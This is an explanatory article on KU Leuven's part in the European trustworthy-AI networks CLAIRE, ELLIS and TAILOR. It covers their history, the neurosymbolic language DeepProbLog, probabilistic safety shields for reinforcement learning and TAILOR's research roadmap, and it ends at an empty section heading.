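# KU Leuven's role in European trustworthy-AI networks

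## How the European AI networks began and how KU Leuven joined them, 2018 to 2020

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, takes part in three European networks that work on trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI): CLAIRE, an association open to research groups from every field of AI; ELLIS, a selective network centred on machine learning; and TAILOR, a project the EU funded from 2020. The university contributed most to TAILOR, where it led research on combining learning with reasoning. It also runs a local ELLIS unit and has a small role in CLAIRE, with a few member groups and two seats on the steering committee of the Brussels office.

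The networks originated in the spring of 2018. On 10 April, 25 European countries signed a letter of intent to do more for AI research, and two weeks later the European Commission published a preliminary strategy. Researchers who thought Europe was falling behind the United States and China saw an opportunity and began to organise. KU Leuven was organising its own AI research at the same time.

### Leuven.AI

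Leuven.AI, KU Leuven's institute for AI, started in 2018 as an initiative to bring together expertise from many faculties, and the university recognised it as an institute in January 2020, according to *Leuven.AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The entry gives its size as more than 100 professors, hundreds of researchers and 500 master's students. These figures are for affiliates, and the professors keep their posts in their own departments. The institute gives them a forum for starting joint projects, contributes to teaching, and offers outsiders a single point of contact for advice, including on ethics and law. *The KU Leuven Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Leuven.AI)*, an entry in the Flemish research register FRIS, describes the mission in similar terms.

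Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist, directs the institute. He received his doctorate from KU Leuven in 1991, held the chair of machine learning in Freiburg from 1999 to 2006, and became known for his work on learning and reasoning, according to ELLIIT's *Luc De Raedt*. In July 2026 the institute's *Members* page listed four co-directors alongside him, including Bart De Moor for liaison with policymakers and Tinne Tuytelaars for research policy.

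Most of the KU Leuven people who matter to the European networks work in three parts of the university. De Raedt and Giuseppe Marra are in the computer science department's group for declarative languages and AI, known as DTAI. (In a declarative language, the programmer states what is true of a problem and the computer works out the steps.) The electrical engineering department, ESAT, includes De Moor and Johan Suykens, who work on the mathematics of learning and control, and the computer-vision researchers Tuytelaars and Matthew Blaschko. Peggy Valcke, Anton Vedder and Jan De Bruyne work at the law faculty's Centre for IT and IP Law, and Nathalie Smuha is also in the law faculty.

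### What the EU means by trustworthy AI

A law faculty has a place in such an institute because "trustworthy" has a fairly exact meaning in EU usage, and only part of it is technical. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission had appointed, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with the rules in force; it is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and it is robust, both technically and in its social setting, since a well-meant system can still do harm. The group left lawfulness to the law itself and spelled out the other two components in seven requirements:

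- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and can step in;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, withstands attack and has a fallback when something fails;
- privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data are sound;
- transparency: people can trace and explain the system's decisions, and know that they are dealing with a machine;
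- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all;
- societal and environmental well-being: its makers count the effects on society and nature;
- accountability: someone answers for the outcome, auditors can examine it, and people who suffer harm have redress.

Computer scientists can work directly on robustness, explanation and some kinds of bias, but accountability is much less a matter of algorithms. The research networks still adopted the whole definition of trustworthy AI. CLAIRE had contributed to that definition through ten supporters who sat in the expert group, according to *Updates*, the association's log of its own activities.

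### Two networks in one year

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, grew out of an open letter in which researchers proposed a European centre for machine learning and related areas. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, followed on 18 June 2018. Holger Hoos writes in *Outreach & service* that he founded it, while at Leiden University, with Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They launched it with a vision document and 600 signatures, and acknowledged the ELLIS letter as an inspiration.

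The founders of CLAIRE wanted to extend that proposal to the rest of AI. Machine learning, in which a program improves from data, was getting most of the attention and money. CLAIRE's *FAQ* cites automated reasoning, in which programs draw logical conclusions, as an example of useful AI outside machine learning. Engineers use it to find errors in chips and software, including the chips that run machine learning. The association added that many experts expected the next advance to come from combining learning with reasoning, and saw that combination as a basis for safe and trustworthy systems.

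De Raedt made the same case on the page of CLAIRE's Brussels office. He argued that a self-driving car has to obey traffic regulations and so has to reason about them, and he compared expecting deep learning to solve all of AI to expecting the invention of rubber tyres to yield better engines. This was on CLAIRE's site by 2021, before the present generation of language models, so it is a position from that time. It still helps to explain why a network for all of AI suited a Leuven group that had spent decades combining logic and learning.

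The two networks also admit people differently. Anyone inside or outside Europe may sign CLAIRE's call, with or without expertise. To join its research network, a group must belong to a non-profit organisation, publish AI research regularly, have its own website and apply. CLAIRE deliberately kept these requirements low, and it reported at the time that 117 groups from 19 countries joined within a week in December 2018. ELLIS selects its members and local units, including KU Leuven's, for scientific excellence. The two networks have since become somewhat closer in scope, as ELLIS's *Unit Leuven* page now describes the network's members as leading scientists in "machine learning and AI".

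In October 2018, the official position of both ELLIS and CLAIRE was that two networks were needed. I/O Magazine (2018) reported that they endorsed each other's proposals as complementary and coordinated their efforts. Their supporters overlapped, and CLAIRE announced an agreement to jointly press for shared infrastructure, including computing power "at Google scale". On this view, a specialised network can hold a high standard in one field while a broad one keeps other fields and smaller countries involved.

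They disagreed, however, about what Europe should build. CLAIRE wanted a central facility with a network of centres around it, modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. ELLIS preferred several sites with no single centre, like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Hoos argued for the hub because competing with a company like Google sometimes means getting the right people together in one place. Daniela Diaconu, the scientific coordinator of ELLIS, replied that no single organisation could meet all the needs now labelled AI. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reported the disagreement in February 2020, just after the Commission had warned that Europe "cannot afford to maintain the current fragmented landscape" of research centres.

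The Commission's warning was that no European centre had enough scale, which would have been true with one network or with five, so it is a weak argument against having two. A better-founded criticism concerns money. In *How to lobby for large international science projects*, a summary of her 2025 study of the CERN campaign, Anna-Lena Rüland observes that EU funds for AI were limited and any such facility would be enormously expensive, so ELLIS had no interest in backing a rival plan. Critics in ELLIS also rejected the comparison with CERN because computing power, unlike a collider, does not have to be in one place. Rüland notes, with some irony, that the promoters of the molecular biology laboratory had once sold it as a CERN for biology.

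### CLAIRE after 2020, and Leuven's seats in Brussels

CLAIRE was an informal campaign for its first year and a half. On 31 January 2020 it became an international non-profit association under Belgian law, a form that many bodies dealing with the EU use because it lets them sign contracts and receive funds. Its research network had 375 member groups by June 2020. The association, now called CAIRNE, says the network has over 500 groups, with some 27,000 employees in 39 countries. It changed its acronym but kept its full name after a legal challenge, because someone else held the trademark on "CLAIRE". It still used the old acronym in November 2023, but the 2025 programme of the European AI conference (ECAI), *EurAI & CAIRNE Event*, lists it as "formerly CLAIRE".

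The Brussels office was formally opened on the same day as the association, but the pandemic delayed its launch event until June 2021. It is hosted by FARI, an AI institute of the two Brussels universities, and is meant to link CLAIRE with Belgian researchers and the EU institutions. De Raedt and De Moor both sat on its steering committee in 2021 and in April 2024, when CLAIRE listed nine members from six Belgian universities. KU Leuven, Ghent and UCLouvain each had two seats. It is uncertain whether both men still hold theirs in 2026. The list is out of date, since Siegfried Nijssen, whom it lists under UCLouvain, now appears among KU Leuven's computer scientists on the Leuven.AI page.

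The seats show that CLAIRE's Belgian organisers wanted Leuven's two best-connected AI professors on board, but they don't show what either man did there. The office listed only three public events between 2018 and 2023. KU Leuven's computer science department, with De Raedt's laboratory under it, also belongs to the research network, as does a computer-vision group at the Sint-Katelijne-Waver campus. De Moor's own research group is not listed. When CLAIRE thanked its sponsors in 2020, it named the two Brussels universities but not KU Leuven.

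CLAIRE has written a good deal about EU policy. A task force led by Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft drew up its ten recommendations in response to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. In August 2021 CLAIRE responded to the draft AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It supported the aim of balancing regulation with innovation but thought the draft did not achieve it, and listed five major issues, twelve specific concerns and fourteen recommendations. It also thought the accompanying funds were too small for the Commission's stated ambitions.

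Funding has been the constant theme since. AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI moonshot proposal* (2023) reported that in November 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics, the European robotics association, proposed a "moonshot" to make Europe a power in trustworthy AI by 2030. Their *Moonshot proposal* put the cost at about EUR 100 billion of public funds over six years, or twelve times CERN's annual budget each year.

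The campaign has partly succeeded, at least in words, since Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the phrase "CERN of AI" in February 2025. But in *The European Commission is playing with words*, the association's leaders, Hoos and Irgens, object that the Commission has put the label on a chain of supercomputing centres and a bundle of research calls. They point out that CERN brings people together physically and rests on a treaty between states, which gives it long-term public money and independence from the Commission and from industry. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of their article from February 2026, traces the argument to a report that CAIRNE published in December 2025. So the association is active, with Hoos, now at Aachen, still its chair and Irgens his deputy. No one from Leuven is named in the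 accounts of these interventions, and it would be a stretch to credit the university with CLAIRE's positions.

### The EU call of 2020

CLAIRE had a more practical effect on Leuven because it led to TAILOR. In 2019 the Commission prepared a call for proposals, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres" (ICT-48-2020), under Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. The call offered EUR 50 million for networks of excellence, projects that pay many research groups to follow a shared programme, exchange staff and write a common agenda.

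CLAIRE and ELLIS tried and failed to write a joint proposal on the foundations of trustworthy AI. The detailed account of the negotiations comes from CLAIRE, so it gives only one side. The two networks first discussed a merger with equal representation. CLAIRE asked for a visible focus on human-centred, trustworthy AI. It also wanted joint coordination or, failing that, Heintz of Linköping as coordinator. According to CLAIRE, ELLIS wanted neither the focus nor Linköping in the lead. ELLIS then offered to run one work package, a self-contained part of the project with its own budget, within CLAIRE's proposal. CLAIRE accepted on 14 September 2019. ELLIS withdrew the offer five days later, and explained much later that the plan had depended on getting similar places in other proposals. By December 2019, CLAIRE had noted that ELLIS now seemed to have embraced trustworthy AI.

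The two camps submitted separate proposals, and both won funding. The Commission chose four of fourteen research proposals: TAILOR, from the CLAIRE side; ELISE, which ELLIS led; HumanE-AI-Net, on AI that works with people; and AI4Media, on AI for the media. A fifth project, VISION, was to coordinate them. CLAIRE members coordinated all five projects except ELISE. Any damage from the split therefore lay in having two networks work on closely related foundations, with a further project to keep them in touch. The associations worked together better when dealing with outside bodies. In September 2020 they jointly protested against cuts to the EU research budget, and in 2021 they helped to found Adra, the association that represents AI, data and robotics in a partnership with the Commission.

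The Commission wanted to reduce fragmentation and make progress on trustworthy AI. It has continued the scheme under Horizon Europe, the successor programme, and its *Networks of Excellence* page puts the total at over EUR 100 million for nine projects, with more than 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. This is not much money for the purpose. CLAIRE's member groups alone reported combined AI budgets of more than EUR 400 million a year in 2020, and the first call, spread over three years, comes to about 4 per cent of that. The moonshot of 2023 would have cost roughly a thousand times as much as all the networks of excellence so far. The networks' funding can pay for joint work between groups that already have their own funds, and it is reasonable to judge the networks by that work.

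TAILOR began in September 2020 with 54 research centres from 20 countries and Heintz as coordinator. ZHAW, a Swiss partner, calls the project a "brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative" on its *TAILOR* page. The talks at the first TAILOR workshop, on 4 and 5 September, covered five themes. De Raedt chaired the one on paradigms and representations, which concerns how to write down knowledge so that a machine can both learn it and reason with it.

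## Leuven's part in TAILOR: combining learning and reasoning, 2020 to 2024

The theme De Raedt chaired at the first workshop became TAILOR's work package 4, which he led. The project ran for four years, until 31 August 2024, according to *H2020*, the project record of VUB, a partner university in Brussels. Older pages list August 2023, the end date before the project was extended. Around 100 more laboratories joined the network without becoming partners.

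TAILOR divided its research among five work packages, numbered 3 to 7, which match the workshop themes in TAILOR (2020). Work package 3 dealt with trustworthiness, and work package 4 with combining different kinds of AI. Work package 5, according to TAILOR's *WP5*, was about how an agent decides and learns how to act. The other two covered reasoning in a social context and AutoAI, the automatic design and tuning of AI systems.

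### Who did what in work package 4

In his 2020 slides, *WP 4*, De Raedt gave the work package the two goals of integrating the paradigms of AI and integrating the communities that study them. He counted five communities, including neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, and statistical relational AI, which combines logic with probability. He also limited the work to the static case, without time or action, "just like in a database".

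Leuven led the work package overall, but other institutions led most of its tasks. De Raedt led Task 4.1, on representations that serve both learning and reasoning. Michela Milano of Bologna led the task on optimisation methods that learn from experience, Marco Gori of Siena the one on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), and Bastian Leibe of Aachen the one on vision and spatial reasoning. Jens Lehmann of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt led two smaller tasks that linked it to the other work packages.

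The group planned three reports, on foundations, applications and links with industry, each due after 18 months, with a revision due after 36. TAILOR lists the group's events from a kick-off in January 2021 to a workshop at a neurosymbolic AI conference in Siena in July 2023. In between, a task force on challenges and benchmarks met seven times, and crossword puzzles were proposed as a benchmark at one workshop. The listed dates and titles show that the communities met, but not what they learned from each other.

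The electrical engineering department's part is harder to find. Its STADIUS research group lists TAILOR among its projects, but the group's page describes the purpose of the whole network and doesn't mention a task for STADIUS. The page also gives the project's broad definitions. "Learning" covers decision trees as well as deep learning, "optimisation" covers continuous and combinatorial problems, and "reasoning" includes deduction, generalising from cases and inferring the likely cause of an observation.

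### The argument for integration

The case for work package 4 was that trustworthy AI needs to learn, reason and optimise, so it cannot rely on one paradigm. Neural networks are good at perception, such as recognising objects in an image, but poor at complex reasoning. Symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules, reason well and let people inspect and verify the result, but they adapt poorly to new or messy data. Because the paradigms differ most visibly in how they represent knowledge, combining them means integrating their representations in a common framework.

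The project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, makes a stronger claim than it needs to in moving from these weaknesses to trustworthy AI. It calls integration "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness, but the EU's seven requirements are only partly technical. The last step of the argument also has a gap, because two systems can work together while each keeps its own representation, just as a person can use a calculator without thinking in binary.

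Of the various dimensions of trust, the work package chose explainability. Its reasoning was that explainability matters most when one is choosing a representation, and that the other dimensions require it too. There is something to this: an auditor who suspects unfair treatment wants to know the grounds for a decision. But robustness, at least, can do without it. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), all of KU Leuven, estimated by a systematic search how small a change to an input would reverse a model's decision. Their method needs no explanation of the decision. (Their acknowledgements name Flemish and university funders and not TAILOR, so this is Leuven work on trustworthy AI from outside the project.)

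### How DeepProbLog combines a network with a rule

The programming language DeepProbLog shows what De Raedt meant by an integrated representation. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues developed it at KU Leuven with partners in Cardiff and Ghent (*DeepProbLog*, 2018), using Flemish and university money, two years before TAILOR began.

It extends ProbLog, an earlier Leuven language for probabilistic logic programming. A ProbLog program consists of facts that hold with stated probabilities and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, that either sets off an alarm, and that Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and then calls. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it sounds with probability 0.28, and Mary calls with probability 0.14. In general, ProbLog multiplies the probabilities within each combination of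 true and false facts, then adds the products for the combinations in which the conclusion holds.

DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of these probabilities. In its best-known example, the program receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. A network reads each image and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. A logical rule defines the answer as the sum of the two digits, so the program doesn't have to learn addition.

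Suppose the network takes image A for a 3 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2, and image B for a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. Only 3 and 5 add up to 8, so

P(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The other possible sums are 13, with probability 0.18, 9 with 0.08, and 14 with 0.02.

The training data contain only pairs of images and their correct sums, with no labels for the individual digits. If the correct sum is 8, the loss, which training is meant to reduce, is −log 0.72, or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the program gave the correct sum a probability of 1. DeepProbLog calculates how the loss changes with each probability that the network supplied. For the reading of A as a 3 this derivative is −0.9/0.72 = −1.25, and for the reading of B as a 5 it is −0.8/0.72 ≈ −1.11. Both are negative, so raising either probability lowers the loss.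 The usual training method for neural networks then uses these derivatives to adjust the network's weights. The network gives a higher probability to A being a 3 and, because its ten probabilities must add up to 1, a lower probability to A being an 8.

Most sums do not determine which digit is in each image. For example, nine ordered pairs add up to 8. But only two zeros make 0 and only two nines make 18, and once the network can read some digits, the sums help it identify the others. Over many examples, it learns to read all ten digits.

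Manhaeve and colleagues compared the DeepProbLog program with an ordinary network that classified each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate, even when they gave the ordinary network a design better suited to the task. After training on single digits, and with a small change to the rules, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not do. The comparison is somewhat unequal because only DeepProbLog was given the rules of addition, but the method is meant to let people write down reliable knowledge they already have instead of collecting data for it.

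The program can also partly explain its answer. It can show that it reached 8 by reading a 3 and a 5, but not why it read the first image as a 3. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), conducted at a conference in Montreal in August 2025, De Raedt said that a proof is in a sense the explanation, but that it does not let him look deep inside the network. He added that a model trained under logical constraints will at least satisfy them, which gives some reason for trust.

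### Safety shields, a result with TAILOR funding

Leuven researchers used the same approach to make reinforcement learning safer. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Yang, Marra and colleagues added a component that steers the agent away from dangerous actions. The published version acknowledges TAILOR's grant, number 952215, alongside Flemish, university and Swedish funding. It was a distinguished paper at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). The paper also goes beyond the static case to which De Raedt had limited work package 4, because it deals with acting.

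A conventional shield blocks unsafe actions, so it has to classify every action as safe or unsafe, although sensor readings are seldom certain. The Leuven shield uses ProbLog to calculate the probability that each action is safe. In the paper's driving example, the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.8, based on the sensors, and a rule sets the probability that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash at 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

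The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose for simplicity that the car can only accelerate or brake, braking is always safe, and the agent would choose each half the time. The probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, and the probability of a safe action rises from 0.64 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes the agent less safe, according to the shield's own model of safety. The shield is weaker than a veto, because the car still accelerates sometimes. They therefore also penalise the agent during training by minus the logarithm of its probability of acting safely, the same kind of loss as in the digit example.

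They tested the method in three simple games, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires; in Pacman, the fires move; and in Car Racing, the agent must stay off the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The table shows how often agents broke the safety rules during training, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the two versions of each game. The sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate but not perfect.

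| Game | No shield | Veto | Veto with random exceptions | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Pacman | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

With the new shield, the agent earned an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.64 without a shield and 0.62 with a veto. The improvement was greatest in Car Racing, where the veto did worse than no shield. The sensors there detect grass but not the car's momentum, so an agent that relies on them completely cannot learn to allow for momentum. In Pacman, however, the new shield was hardly better than a veto with random exceptions, and in the harder version the agent still broke the rules almost 9,000 times during training. The results support having a shield use uncertain readings as they are instead of rounding them to yes or no. The experiment was still far simpler than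 driving a real car, because the games have only five possible actions and the researchers wrote the safety rules for each one.

### The cost of exact calculation

When Yang and colleagues extended the Pacman agent's shield to look two and then three steps ahead instead of one, violations fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.57. But ProbLog turns each program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and the circuit's size grew from 116 to 1,073 and then 8,246. At four steps it reached 373,676, and a single evaluation took 27 seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second for one step. They report no safety result for four steps.

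The problem is general, because exact inference in probabilistic logic is #P-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Demers asked De Raedt about critics' worry that neurosymbolic AI might lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of logic. He agreed that this was a risk and that fully combining probability, logic and neural networks takes a lot of computation. He proposed building specific systems for specific cases, such as an efficient neurosymbolic automaton that one of his students had just presented. He also pointed out that neural networks became popular only after engineers had put years of work into running them on graphics processors. His answer is reasonable, but specialised systems lose some of the generality that made a single integrated language attractive.

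Research on the problem has continued. The Flemish register FRIS lists two 2024 papers by De Raedt and colleagues, one on how hard probabilistic neurosymbolic learning is and one on scaling it up. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) applies a different inference method to DeepProbLog programs. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) applied the shields to MiniHack, a more complex game. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on the Leuven shields, those shields can look several steps ahead if the program describes future transitions, but this "may be cumbersome to specify exactly".

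### The argument in 2026

AI systems built on neural networks now prove theorems that had been open problems, so the premise that neural networks reason poorly, which was plausible in 2020, is now false. In 2025 De Raedt told Demers that he had never expected to see language models write programs so well in his lifetime. He also said that it would be "cool" to build reliable proof systems from them, with real guarantees, but that this was not happening yet. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its language model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

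The separate claim that guarantees need explicit symbols has held up much better. People can trust formal proofs because a checking program tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects a faulty proof, whoever wrote it. Somebody also has to state the property to be proved in a formal language, for example that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. So the work package was right about what symbolic methods contribute.

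But these proofs are evidence against its conclusion that the representations must be integrated. The language model writes a proof and the checker reads it, and neither depends on how the other works. De Raedt asks for more than this. He told Demers that a proper combination should contain both pure logic and pure neural networks as special cases, whereas in practice one of the two usually gets lost. This is a good test of a unified theory, but a system may not have to pass it to be trustworthy.

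Closer integration makes more sense when the input comes from the physical world, because no proof checker can establish that an image shows a 3 or that the road ahead is clear. The system has to carry its uncertainty about what it perceives through the rules to the decision, as DeepProbLog and the shields do. The result is only as reliable as the network's probabilities and the rules people have written.

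### Papers, training and what followed

TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles by February 2022, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. More than 50 were "A-level", and just over 14 had authors from two or more partners. About one in seven articles was therefore a joint paper, which seems low for a network meant to overcome fragmentation. However, the pandemic prevented all travel during the 18-month reporting period, and a new collaboration often needs a year or more to produce a paper. TAILOR also had a fund for joint projects and long research visits, which it expected to attract more interest once people could travel.

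Such counts can measure how much researchers published, but not whether the network made them more productive. The shields paper, for example, acknowledges TAILOR, but it also had several other sources of funding, and its only institutions are KU Leuven and Örebro University in Sweden, where De Raedt also has a post. The group might well have written it without the network. A better measure would compare how often the same partners published together before and after 2020, though some of any increase might still come from groups that had already planned to collaborate.

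The network's contribution is easier to see in activities that no single group would have organised. TAILOR founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) with VISION and the three other networks from the 2020 call. AIDA gives doctoral students access to teaching and expertise across Europe. TAILOR also surveyed its partners' doctoral programmes, planned a joint curriculum and ran summer schools, the first in Bologna. Other work packages and partners also contributed to these activities, the research roadmap and the workshops with industry.

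The research continued in Leuven after TAILOR ended. According to FRIS, De Raedt's "Deep Probabilistic Logics", funded by the European Research Council, began shortly afterwards, in autumn 2024. A postdoctoral project on neurosymbolic AI for trustworthy machine learning followed in January 2026.

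## The research agendas on trustworthy AI, 2022 to 2024

The networks of excellence did research and also wrote agendas setting out the problems they thought researchers should work on next and funders should support. TAILOR's agenda, which it called a roadmap, covered 2022 to 2030. TAILOR then wrote a common agenda with other networks, which later contributed to advice on how the EU should spend its research money.

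### How TAILOR wrote its roadmap

The main authors were Michela Milano of Bologna, who also led the optimisation task in work package 4, and Marc Schoenauer of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. A draft of TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* describes their method. They studied earlier European agendas and sent a questionnaire to an extended editorial board, but received too few answers to build a roadmap on, so each scientific work package held a workshop for its partners instead. More than 80 people discussed the first draft in February 2022, and their comments led to several improvements, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022). That June, only members of the TAILOR network could comment, and outside groups were to comment on the second version.

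KU Leuven contributed through work package 4. De Raedt, who led it, sat on the extended board with the other research work package leaders. His work package supplied the material for a chapter on integrating AI paradigms, which cites a survey by De Raedt and colleagues in a footnote. Milano and Schoenauer's institutions then merged everyone's contributions, and the text does not show who wrote which sentence. Leuven can be credited only with coordinating the group behind that chapter, which takes up about two pages of a fifty-page document.

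TAILOR also worked with VISION, HumanE-AI-Net and CLAIRE to organise three workshops with industry, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare. The workshops drew 180 experts from academia, industry and politics. In the public-sector workshop, participants suggested a register of the algorithms in use and asked whether an independent institution could guarantee the safety of AI systems. Participants in the mobility workshop discussed letting self-driving cars break traffic rules in an emergency, which would make the cars much harder to certify.

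The healthcare workshop gave work package 4 some support. Participants thought that combining learning with reasoning would help with rare diseases, where data come from few patients but much biomedical knowledge is already established. They also thought that opaque models had proved useful in genomics research but that clinical practice needed fully explainable systems. TAILOR led the workshops, so this support was not entirely independent.

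### The chapter on integrating paradigms

The chapter from Leuven's work package is more cautious than TAILOR's original case for integration. It leaves open whether AI needs one universal representation or works better with several distinct ones. It also calls for languages that combine symbols with neural networks and remain tractable, meaning a computer can finish the calculation in a reasonable time. Tractability was a problem for the Leuven shields when they looked several steps ahead.

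TAILOR considered three kinds of neurosymbolic system promising but not yet well understood. The first builds logical rules and constraints into learning, as DeepProbLog does. The second combines learning with optimisation, the search for the best decision under given constraints. Suppose a courier can choose between two routes that take 30 and 40 minutes. A forecast of 38 and 37 minutes is off by 11 minutes in total but leads the courier to take the slower route. A forecast of 15 and 60 minutes is off by 35 but still leads the courier to take the faster one. A method called "smart predict and optimise" therefore trains the forecasting model on the quality of the resulting decision rather than the accuracy of the forecast. The third kind extracts knowledge graphs from text, or combines language with vision.

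Most of this software still consisted of academic prototypes. TAILOR listed this among the barriers to industrial use, along with a lack of good data, especially in small firms, and a lack of ready-made products.

### Six dimensions of trust

The roadmap divides trustworthy AI into explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy, and sustainability. Human agency and oversight, the first of the EU's seven requirements, is not among these headings and comes up only later, in the chapter on how agents decide what to do. The roadmap reduces societal and environmental well-being mostly to energy use and carbon emissions.

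Developers can make AI explainable by building a model that people can understand or by explaining an opaque one afterwards. To explain an opaque model, they can imitate the whole model with a simpler one or explain a single decision, for example by finding how much more income would have got a refused loan approved. Most models learn only correlations, but someone who wants to act on an explanation needs to know the causes. Methods for learning causes from data work poorly when there are thousands of variables or hidden factors that affect both the supposed cause and its effect.

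The dimensions can also conflict. An auditor checking whether a system discriminates has to know who belongs to which group, and anonymisation may remove that information. TAILOR asks researchers to measure how anonymisation, encryption and added noise affect accuracy, fairness and explanations. It doesn't propose a way to decide which dimension should take priority.

TAILOR wants industry to have methods, in each dimension, for assessing whether existing systems comply with the guidelines, repairing those that don't, and designing new ones that do. A bank could assess a lending model by comparing its errors across groups, repair it by retraining it on better data, or design its successor with a limit on the difference in errors. This approach is practical because many organisations already have AI systems and can't start again. It also makes assessment especially important, since organisations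 have to detect a fault before they can repair it.

### Twelve recommendations

The draft ends with seven short-term and five long-term recommendations, shortened here.

| Subject | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods for measuring trustworthiness | Tools that audit systems continuously and correct problems |
| Science | Formalisms that people can interpret, with metrics; agents that combine explicit models with learning; benchmarks for AutoAI; AutoAI fit for real-world use | Agents that know when they need supervision; agents that reason about beliefs and goals; safe AutoAI for organisations with little expertise |
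| Innovation | Reusable hybrid methods, with benchmarks; explanations suited to different users | Systems designed and verified for trust from the start |

Of the roadmap's twelve recommendations, the call for reusable hybrid methods most clearly reflects the subject of work package 4, while three are devoted to AutoAI. None of the twelve names privacy, sustainability or foundation models, although the roadmap discusses all three at length.

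### Measuring trustworthiness

To measure safety, researchers have to estimate how often a system fails and in what circumstances. An average benchmark score is a poor guide to the circumstances, because a vision system that is right 99 times in 100 may make nearly all its mistakes at night. The system's confidence also has to be accurate. When it reports 90 per cent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten.

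Fairness is harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay it. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly those 90 people. It would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 60 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other. To approve 45 per cent of each group, it would have to turn down 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not. Somebody has to decide whether the bank should equalise its errors or its approval rates.

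Heintz, TAILOR's coordinator, raised a similar question when the project presented the roadmap. *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (Törneholm, 2022) quotes him asking whether justice means giving everyone equal shares or giving people what they need to reach the same level. He expected an answer to take a long time. Better metrics can show the trade-offs of each choice, but people still have to choose. A single trust score would make the problem harder, because it would also require weighing fairness against privacy or safety.

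TAILOR's long-term aim is continuous auditing, since a system that passed its tests can become unreliable when the data or its surroundings change.

### Agents that know when to ask

An agent with "adjustable autonomy" judges whether it should take a decision on its own and, if not, asks for human supervision. TAILOR's examples are a self-driving car that hands back control and a robot that asks someone to press a lift button.

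In the simplest version, the agent compares expected costs. If p is the probability that it will make a mistake, L the loss from that mistake and c the cost of asking, it should ask when

p × L > c,

provided that the person can prevent the mistake. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 1 per cent chance of causing EUR 5,000 of damage, and calling a colleague costs EUR 5. The expected loss is EUR 50, so the robot should ask. But if it wrongly estimates the chance at 0.05 per cent, it calculates an expected loss of EUR 2.50 and goes ahead. An agent can therefore ask at the right time only if it has a good estimate of its own errors, which brings back the problem of measurement. Participants in the mobility workshop proposed Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, for deciding when a car should hand over control.

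TAILOR aims to go well beyond such cases, so that an agent also asks when it is able to do something but the decision seems questionable or unethical. This requires the agent to recognise a moral problem, and agents with poor moral judgement are the least likely to do so. Developers can get around this by requiring approval for fixed classes of action, such as spending money, but this produces many needless requests, which people may begin to approve without reading. TAILOR classed the problem as long-term. Companies have since deployed agents based on language models without waiting for a solution.

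### Foundation models: the 2022 judgements in 2026

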